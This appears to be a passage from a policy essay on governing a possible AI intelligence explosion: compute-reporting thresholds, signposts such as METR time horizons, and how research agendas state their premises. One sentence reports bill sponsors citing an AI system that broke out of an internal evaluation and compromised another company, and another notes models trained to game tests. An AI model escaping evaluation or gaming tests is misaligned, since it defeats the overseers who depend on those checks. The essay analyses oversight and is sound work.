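| Reports are cheap | Yes, if the government can keep them secret | Yes, if the line rises as compute gets cheaper | Yes, on the same condition |
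| They inform every later policy | Not unless they cover experiments and internal use | They inform most policies on developers | They inform few policies on how people use AI |
| Nobody can produce them later | Largely true | Partly true | Mostly false |

The case for starting now is strongest in an early explosion, but reports on single training runs also leave out the most in that scenario. In the slower scenarios, the reports contain more of what officials need, but waiting does less harm. The current laws probably justify the cost they impose on the largest developers in all three scenarios, but "no-regret" is too strong a term for a rule that only counts training runs.

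### How a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. If efficiency improves *r*-fold a year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP will need this much after *t* years:

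compute needed = 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that would have just crossed the American threshold will need barely more compute than the European threshold after two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the model will drop below the European threshold in about 15 months. If AI made the threefold progress happen ten times as fast, the tenfold drop from the American threshold to the European one would take two and a half months, less than the time between two quarterly reports.

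Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against relying on such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that Meta's far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed less than a year later. By the rule of thumb above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. Hooker wanted any threshold to be updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

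A fixed compute threshold can end up covering routine work as compute gets cheaper, while missing smaller, more efficient models with worrying capabilities. A July review of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this criticism of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

A legislature could lower the reporting threshold every year to keep up with efficiency, but this would undermine the premise that reporting is a small burden. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. A developer could reach that in 100 days with about 1,100 H100s, for about $5 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Many start-ups and some universities could afford this, and officials would have to read their reports.

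It may be better to let the reporting threshold rise and accept that it misses smaller models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that greater efficiency helps the largest developers too. They will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and smaller developers will reach it later. Governments can therefore use reports from a few leading companies to anticipate what many others will soon be able to do. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about two years behind, but in an early intelligence explosion the gap might be a few months. The reports would also give no warning of a dangerous capability that smaller developers found and the leaders missed.

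### Compute that goes into running a model

*Inference* means running a trained model. Developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model work for longer on each problem, so some of the compute that once went into training now goes into inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that a rapid shift to inference could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds if companies use the inference to serve customers. The effect is less clear if they use it internally, for instance by training the next model on answers that the current one took a long time to produce. That could revive progress from training or lead to a form of self-improvement.

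*Beyond Training* (2026) makes the criticism more general, arguing that existing thresholds don't cover inference at all. It cites four ways a developer can build a highly capable system while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Some laws would add the compute used for fine-tuning to the original total, but they would still leave out inference compute.

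Even so, *Beyond Training* keeps the threshold as a way to identify potentially capable models at the training stage. Several supporters want it only for that purpose. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat it as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it an excellent filter but would add capability tests, exemptions and regular reviews. Hooker's criticism does much more damage to the claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP than to the use of the threshold to draw up a short list of companies to question.

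Inference also runs on chips, so compute reporting can remain useful as training thresholds become less so, provided the reports cover more than training. If a company moves half its compute from training to inference, a report on its data centres will show the change, but a count of its training runs won't.

### Three repairs

A government could ask each large developer for its *total research compute*, divided between training, experiments and AI systems doing research. In the example above, the 1,000 experiments would appear as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The number wouldn't go out of date as efficiency improved, because officials could compare it with the company's last report and with its rivals' reports. But developers would disagree about what counts as an experiment, and the breakdown would reveal commercial plans. The total could also stay flat throughout a software-driven explosion, since the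 gains would come from using the same chips better.

Reports on *internal use* would address that problem more directly. California and New York already require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But under New York's current guidance, the summary is due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a company starts using a dangerous model on 1 January, officials may not read about it until 30 April. That four-month delay is tolerable under steady progress but could last for a third of an early explosion. New York's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but automating research doesn't count as one.

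Two bills in Congress would have AI developers disclose more. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audits for self-improving AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviews. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill's sponsors cite an AI system that broke out of an internal evaluation and compromised another company in an incident no federal agency foresaw. A report on training compute would not have revealed that risk, but one on internal use might have. However, the sponsors tie the evaluators' new power to testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without an agreement might be able to avoid it. They should require every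 large developer to provide the figures.

The third repair is to select companies by size instead of models by compute. A June paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, much as US regulators already do in finance and insurance. Such a rule would still work if developers moved compute from training to inference or replaced one big run with many experiments.

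However, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell has no revenue, so it would escape California's and New York's extra duties even if it trained the world's best model. Research spending is a better measure of size for such companies. The FRONTIER Act as introduced seems to have combined several approaches. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that officials could change by rule, while a co-sponsor quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research.

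These repairs can be combined. Research spending or training compute can determine which companies report, and those companies should report their total research compute and internal use. This would cover an early explosion much better than today's laws do, without costing the largest companies much more. It would still do little for a hospital regulator in a world where AI spreads slowly.

All three depend on companies reporting honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. New York's law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which wouldn't deter a company that expected to win a race to superintelligence. Inspectors could at least compare a company's figures with its chip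 purchases and electricity use, and whistleblowers could report what it left out.

### Licences and caps are a different choice

A reporting rule leaves a company free to train and use its model, whereas a licensing rule requires it to get permission and a cap limits how much compute it may use. Licences and caps can be worthwhile, but their value depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress explodes early, the power to stop a training run might prevent a catastrophe. If AI spreads slowly, a cap could delay useful products for years and protect the companies that already have a licence.

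Two of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe go well beyond reporting. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, when an early explosion might already be over, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

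A government that may need to issue emergency orders has good reason to require reports first, since officials can't stop a training run they don't know about. Opponents of licensing worry that reporting would make licensing easier too. Once a government has a register of developers and data centres, it needs only a small legal change to turn that register into a list of licence holders. Anyone who thinks licences would do great harm should count some of that risk against reporting, and if they think the risk is high enough, reporting is no longer a no-regret measure for them.

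The erosion calculation also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about monitoring data centres to limit who has powerful AI. To stop everyone from building a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, inspectors would now have to watch runs as small as about a thirtieth of that size, even at the threefold rate. Reporting doesn't need such wide coverage because it can be useful with only five companies on the list, whereas a ban fails as soon as one capable developer evades it.

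A compute figure is also too crude to justify a ban by itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risk and that training compute is an even less direct one. It therefore recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature could use the reporting law to require evidence beyond the compute figure, such as a failed safety test, before any official may stop a model, and leave licences and caps to separate bills.

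## Signs that show which scenario is unfolding

An official who receives a company's figures on compute and internal use needs to know which of them should change the government's plans, and a research team that has started writing emergency plans has the same problem. Both need *signposts*, which are observable measures chosen in advance whose values show which scenario is unfolding and prompt a change of plan.

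### Gas fields and sea walls

The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army in the early 1990s. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from failed assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Planners therefore list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those that could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts for each.

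A famous example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners realised that a political thaw could end the agreement, and they named reformers whose rise would signal a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from one of Shell's own planners, though, and people tend to remember the signposts that worked.

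Dutch water researchers later made the method more exact. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, distinguish a signpost, which is the information to track, from a *trigger*, which is the value at which a planned action begins. The trigger has to allow for lead time:

latest date to decide = date the new measure must work − lead time

Suppose a sea wall will be too low by 2060 and a new one takes 15 years to build. The government must decide by 2045 whether to build it, so it needs to see the warning signs before then.

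*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how a group of ten experts in the Netherlands watches for changes that would require new measures against floods and droughts. They track the global sea level as well as the level along the Dutch coast, because the global figure fluctuates less and should reveal a change sooner. They also track how often the storm barriers close. Indicators of damage or disruption tend to react later than indicators of the underlying cause, but are more convincing to officials, whose job is to prevent the damage.

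### Four tests for a signpost

Haasnoot and colleagues want signposts to be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to the way institutions make decisions. For AI governance, these criteria can be turned into four tests:

- The measure takes different values in different scenarios.
- It changes early enough for people to act.
- Outsiders can check it.
- Somebody has committed to a response.

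Bayes' rule gives the first test a precise form:

odds of a fast takeoff after a reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if takeoff is fast ÷ chance of the reading if takeoff is slow)

An observation that is equally likely in both scenarios doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks. For example, a new model that breaks every record is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion if steady progress would also have produced it.

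Outside checks matter more for measurements of AI progress than for measurements of river levels, because AI companies have more to gain from misreporting. A company could attract investors by exaggerating how much research its models do, or avoid regulation by understating it.

### What the current indicators show

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR could only say the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because its current tasks don't give reliable results above that.

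METR's time-horizon measure stopped working just as it was becoming most useful. METR's January 2026 table put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates from Britain's AISI and from Anthropic were closer to four months. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 206 hours at the faster rate and 96 hours at the slower one. METR would need much longer tasks to tell these apart.

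Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anyone can follow the index, but we would expect a steady rise both under steady progress and in the year before an early explosion. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it could miss progress at a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

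Benchmarks are also limited as measures of automated research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose which ideas to pursue. It is unclear how much a better benchmark score makes real researchers more productive.

Company data are more directly relevant. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic defined the index and used its own models to make the ratings. It has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, whereas METR estimated in October that the pace was about twice the historical rate.

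The share of research work that AI leads is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and people divided their time among the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to help a good deal with the other 74%. Even if AI led nearly all the work, a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow research down.

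OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Intervention rates are a promising indicator because they should fall sharply before AI can do research unsupervised. But OpenAI currently chooses the tasks, measures the results and decides when it has reached the milestone.

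Business adoption is easier to verify. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

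These figures help distinguish steady progress from slow spread, but they would give almost no warning of an early explosion, because it could happen inside a few companies before other firms changed how they worked.

| Indicator | Differs between scenarios? | Early enough? | Can outsiders check it? | Response agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Yes, but only while the tasks are long enough | Yes | Yes, for models METR can test | None known |
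| Epoch's index | Only once the trend bends | Perhaps not for an early explosion | Yes, for models outsiders can test | None known |
| Share of research Claude leads | Yes | Yes | Only with Anthropic's help | No |
| Human intervention in OpenAI's research tasks | Yes | Yes | Only with OpenAI's help | No |
| Business adoption | Mainly between the two slower scenarios | Too late for an early explosion | Yes | None known |

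The measures that would give the earliest warning are the hardest for outsiders to check, and companies haven't said what they would do about them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its published automation metrics that would trigger limits. Until they do, these metrics can't serve as signposts, though they are still informative.

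### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

None of these indicators directly measures whether AI progress is feeding on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose one that would. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their simplified model, this happens when:

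return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose the three factors are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7. Their product is 0.84, so progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If better AI raised the second factor to 2, the product would be 1.12, and progress would accelerate even if people added neither.

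Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, using Epoch's index, is that the condition holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest around 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive each year, while meeting the threshold would make it about 7.1 times as productive.

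On this estimate, the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data and model are very uncertain and that the return has recently been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The missing data could easily change the answer. The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves, counting every stage of development, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Using the highest estimate instead of the lowest nearly doubles the first factor if the growth of research effort stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI that does research.

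They therefore want companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If companies supplied these figures, the product of the three factors would probably be the best single indicator of an early explosion, because it would show whether progress was likely to speed up further rather than how fast it had been so far.

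### Who should collect better figures

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a broader set of metrics and suggest who should track each one. Companies would record how researchers divide their time, which important decisions they leave to AI, and what permissions AI systems have. They would also compare how quickly AI automates safety research with how quickly it automates other research. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

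The metrics are meant to be read together. If companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. But *Comprehension Audits* objects that many of the metrics lag behind events, and that Chan and colleagues don't specify when automation becomes excessive. The objection about lag is fair for records of defects, which reviewers may discover months later, but weaker for tests of what AI could do, which can give warning before companies rely on it.

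Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide an early explosion, which would probably begin in one company. If AI did 80% of the research at one company and 10% at each of four others of the same size, the industry average would be 24%. So a few officials or auditors need to see each company's figures, even if the public sees only the average.

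### AI doing half the researchers' work

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to agree on a trigger in advance because people may never recognise an intelligence explosion if each step towards it is modest. But they don't say who would measure when AI had automated half of researchers' labour, or how.

Whether the trigger has been met could depend on how labour is measured. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so if labour means writing code, the trigger had already been met. If it means leading the work, the figure was 26% in August. If it means researchers the company no longer needs, the trigger could still be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

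Researchers' jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Once AI writes the code, people spend more time checking it, so a survey of their current duties might never show AI doing half the work. It would be better to list the tasks researchers did in a fixed year, such as 2024, weight them by the hours each took, and measure what share AI can now do without help. That list would gradually become less relevant, but it would give everyone the same baseline.

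Only the companies have the necessary records, and they have reasons to overstate or understate the figure. An outside auditor with permanent access could probably produce a credible one every month. One-off investigations like METR's, which took 11 weeks, won't be enough.

The share of research that Claude leads gives a rough idea of whether the trigger would come in time, but two readings, from February and August, aren't enough to show whether it is growing in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. If the share keeps growing by about 4 percentage points a month, its average rate between those readings, it will reach 50% in February 2027 and 90% almost ten months later. If it follows an S-shaped curve through both readings, it reached 50% in October 2026 and will take less than four months to go from there to 90%.

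Subtracting 11 weeks for an investigation leaves about five weeks to seven months before the share reaches 90%. That may be enough time to carry out a plan officials have already practised, but it isn't enough to negotiate a treaty. Even urgent decisions can take weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US regulators didn't meet to consider emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice of the meeting.

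A 50% trigger is therefore late for starting preparations, though it could work for activating them. Governments could set an earlier trigger, such as 25%, for drafting emergency rules and arranging access for auditors. By Anthropic's figures, that point passed in August 2026. Reaching either level wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun, since in Cunningham and colleagues' model even full automation can fail to produce one if good ideas become harder to find or chips run short.

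### What a signal is worth

A better signal can take a lot of work to get, so it helps to know how much it would improve the team's choices. In the earlier hypothetical example, project A (emergency plans) is worth 10 points in a fast takeoff and 1 in a slow one, while project B (institutions for slow adoption) is worth 0 and 8. At even odds, A is better, with an expected value of 5.5 compared with 4 for B.

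Now suppose a signal correctly identifies the takeoff speed 80% of the time, whichever speed is the true one.

- If it points to a fast takeoff, the team chooses A and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2.
- If it points to a slow takeoff, the team chooses B and expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

Each result is equally likely, so the expected value rises to 7.3. A perfect signal would raise it to 9. A signal that is right less than about 59% of the time is worth nothing, because the team should choose A whatever it shows.

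But the team may have to wait for the signal, and the projects lose value in the meantime. If a share *s* of their value is left when the signal arrives, waiting is worth 7.3*s*, which exceeds 5.5 only if *s* is more than about 75%.

The team can do better by starting A immediately and switching to B if the signal points to a slow takeoff. If it can drop A without penalty, the expected value is:

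0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 6.4*s* = 4.1 + 3.2*s*

At *s* = 75%, this comes to 6.5 points, one point more than either waiting or sticking with A. Switching remains worthwhile as long as more than 44% of B's value is left.

Delay would almost certainly lose more value in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, which makes starting with A look even better. Suppose 30% of the value remains in a fast takeoff when the signal arrives, compared with 95% in a slow one. Waiting is then worth only 4.3 points, while starting A and being ready to switch is worth 7.1. A team that considers the two scenarios equally likely should therefore start with the project that can't wait and use the signal to decide whether to stop, contrary to the usual advice to wait for better evidence.

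### False alarms

Someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance should respond differently to the same signal. After an alarm that is right 80% of the time, her probability rises only to 31%, because false alarms from the many slow futures outnumber true ones from the few fast futures. A is better than B only above 41%, so she should stay with B. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise her probability to 64%, and she should then switch to A.

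Independent alarms are hard to find. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both depend on how the same models perform on tests. If developers have trained models to do unusually well on tests, both measures will be too high. Alarms from one of these measures and from an audit of a company's internal research would be much stronger evidence than alarms from both measures.

A real acceleration can also be a false alarm if it soon stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe *growth spurts*, in which AI greatly improves one part of AI development but not another. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises that only to about 2. Observers would see progress suddenly speed up and might reasonably conclude that an explosion had begun, but the spurt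 would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

Auditors could tell a spurt from an explosion only if they knew which kinds of algorithm AI was improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Faster progress in designing new kinds of model would be more alarming.

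Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Keeping the first response small eases this trade-off. When the Dutch experts saw signs that sea levels might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, the government commissioned more research but didn't bring forward any building work. A government could similarly respond to an early sign of an AI explosion with an audit within days, and issue emergency orders only if the audit confirmed the sign.

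Mengesha points out that live indicators also need steady funding and skilled analysts, without which they turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Indicators can lose their usefulness quickly. METR's time horizon, for example, worked well in January 2026 but had reached its limit by May.

### Readings that fit more than one scenario

If Epoch's best score doesn't rise for six months, technical progress may have stalled, companies may have agreed to pause, or a company may be using a much better model internally without releasing it. People who expect slow progress will favour the first explanation, while those who expect an early intelligence explosion will favour the last. Data on internal use and research compute could help distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason to extend reporting beyond training runs.

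Low business adoption is just as ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it because organisations take decades to change. But Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could rapidly improve at developing better algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. Research inside AI companies would then speed up while the rest of the economy barely changed.

Even direct measures of oversight can mislead. Under Chan and colleagues' analysis, researchers might spend more time reviewing AI's work either because automation has freed them from routine tasks or because AI is making more errors that need their attention. Counting the defects later found in work they approved would help show which explanation is right.

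An indicator can also become less informative once it triggers a rule. If a company faces restrictions when AI leads half its research, it can assign a person to approve each project and report that people lead every project. An auditor should vary the questions and compare the answers with records of who did the work.

Researchers can best avoid reading the evidence to suit their prior views by writing down how they will interpret it before it arrives. A team that starts on the draft pause agreement in January 2027 could decide then to move to slower projects if, by the end of the year, outside auditors find that nobody has paused and that research at the leading companies is no faster than in 2026. If the auditors can't get access, the team should record that it has learned very little, and not count the lack of findings as evidence that progress is slow.

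## How research agendas state their assumptions

A team can decide in advance how to interpret the evidence only if it knows which of its assumptions the evidence bears on. A research agenda is the natural place to state those assumptions, since it is meant to guide months or years of other people's work. But most agendas don't fully state what must be true for their questions to be worth answering.

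Practice varies widely across six works from 2024 to 2026. Two are catalogues of questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 questions for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) covers technical tools. Two others, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and Narayanan and Kapoor's original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, each argue for a view of AI's future and draw priorities from it.

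The other two are from 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) published questions for its new research body, the Anthropic Institute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) followed in September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Alan Chan also led the earlier proposal for metrics of automated research.

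We can check whether each of the six agendas states its premise, gives that premise a probability, identifies the projects that depend on it, and says what those projects would be worth if it were false.

### What the authors say they assume

Barnett and Scher are the most open about their assumptions. In an appendix, they list the ones that readers are most likely to dispute, which they collected from discussions with others in the field. They assume, for example, that countries could agree on a long halt to advanced AI development, that governments could enforce it, and that a superintelligent AI would probably be misaligned whichever country built it.

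The agenda assumes much less about timelines than its tone suggests. The summary warns that AI will exceed humans at most cognitive tasks "very soon", while the appendix assumes only that dangerous systems will arrive "within years to decades, rather than centuries". Every median date in the forecasts compared earlier, from 2027 to 2050, fits that description. The premise is therefore probably true, but it is too broad to help a researcher choose between a four-month project and an eight-year one. The agenda's takeoff premise, that AI will go from human level to superhuman in less than a decade, is nearly as broad.

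Anthropic gives no timeline in its agenda, although when it launched the Institute it said it expected "far more dramatic progress over the next two years", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The omission matters because some of the agenda's questions rest on opposite assumptions. One is how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. Another is how people will become experts once AI does the junior work that used to train them, which is important if law firms still need senior lawyers in 2045 but hardly matters if AI surpasses every lawyer in 2028.

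Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues sort their problems by task (assessing, verifying or securing something) and by target (data, compute, models or deployed systems). This works well for an engineer looking for a problem to solve, but it doesn't separate a test she could finish in a few months from a security feature that has to be designed into chips. The chip feature would take years to reach data centres, so working on it is a bet that advanced AI will arrive later.

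Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) includes a premise about pace in its abstract, but only as something that "could be" true. Chan and colleagues later put theirs in their title as a question, defining it as a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Who gives a probability

MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest. They see a "roughly even chance" that AI working on AI software would make progress accelerate without any additional chips. They then ask what happens if it doesn't, and argue that very rapid progress would follow anyway. Over a decade, they expect the compute used for the largest training runs to grow 10,000-fold, training efficiency about 1,000-fold and the compute for running models another 10,000-fold:

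growth in AI research effort = 10⁴ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹

Without the feedback loop, growth averages more than twelvefold a year. With it, total growth over the decade is 10¹⁶-fold, or about 40-fold a year. Human research effort would grow by only about half over the decade at its present rate. The feedback loop therefore affects how extreme the acceleration is, but the argument for expecting an acceleration doesn't depend on it.

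This is a good way to treat a doubtful premise. But the argument also depends on AI matching human researchers before the growth in compute runs out, and they are vaguer about that. They write of "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the decade, and cite a Metaculus median of mid-2030 for the first general AI system. By July 2026, that median had moved to October 2032. Readers can notice the change only because the two authors gave a date and a source.

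Narayanan and Kapoor call slow spread their "median outcome" but say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median is a claim about probability, since it puts half the chance on either side. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. That suggests two separate clusters of outcomes, in which case a median only shows which cluster is more likely. The chance of a fast takeoff could be 2% or 45%. In the hypothetical choice between emergency plans and institutions for slow adoption, the better project changed at 41%, so a team that accepts their view still can't tell which to choose.

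Chan and colleagues give no overall probability either, but they break the premise into parts and report the evidence on each. The best numbers are for the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, *r* has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, as does the product of three factors in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

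Other factors might well slow or stop the acceleration. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop it. They have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much training runs of three months or more would slow the acceleration. This list is more useful to a planner than a single figure because she can see which new results should change her mind, though she still has to estimate the probability herself.

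### Which projects depend on the premise

Barnett and Scher group their research questions into four scenarios, which differ in how governments respond to AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

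A table then marks how helpful each of their 18 most important questions is in each scenario. Six help in all four, including the question of how companies and the US government should respond to an AI emergency. The question of how a US project would notice that its strategy had become too dangerous helps only in the scenario with such a project. Readers can therefore see which questions are useful in every scenario and which depend on the scenario, which none of the other five works allows. But the table covers only politics, so an emergency plan could be useful in all four scenarios and still be worthless because it took three years to write.

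The two authors also explain that they focus on a halt because of how likely the scenarios are and how much their work could achieve in each. They are applying the rule of probability times leverage, but they don't give numbers. Two people who put the chance of a halt at 2% and 30% could both accept the rule and still disagree about nearly every project.

One group of proposals from Chan and colleagues would test their premise. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they want companies to report how they divide research spending, which would allow a better estimate of *r*. Their other proposals would have very different effects if no intelligence explosion occurred. A limit on how far capabilities may increase within a given period would burden companies little if progress stayed slow, because none would reach it. Running automated research on networks cut off from the internet would slow a company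 down with or without an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor best address what happens if the premise is false, since they mark which of their four groups of policies could backfire. Barnett and Scher argue that the means to halt AI would also help against terrorism, so people who don't fear misaligned AI should want them too. They say only that being wrong about their other assumptions would affect their plans, not how.

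| Work | States a premise? | Gives a probability? | Ties projects to it? | Considers that it may be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues | Not on timelines or takeoff | No | No, sorts by task and target | No |
| Barnett and Scher | Yes, in an appendix | No | Yes, by political scenario | Partly |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Yes | For the feedback loop | Partly, through their tests of what can wait | For the feedback loop |
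| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Only "median" | Yes, in four groups of policies | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not in the agenda | No | In a few "if" questions | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes, with a definition | No, only evidence on each part | Mainly the requests for data | Partly |

### A short form for a premise

Nobody in the table does all four things, although each is easy by itself. A researcher could cover them, and add a signpost, in five lines:

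- **Assumption:** what has to happen, by when, in terms that someone could check.
- **Probability:** a range, with its date and source.
- **Projects:** the work that depends on it.
- **Value if it fails:** what the work would still be worth.
- **What would change the plan:** an observation, and the response to it.

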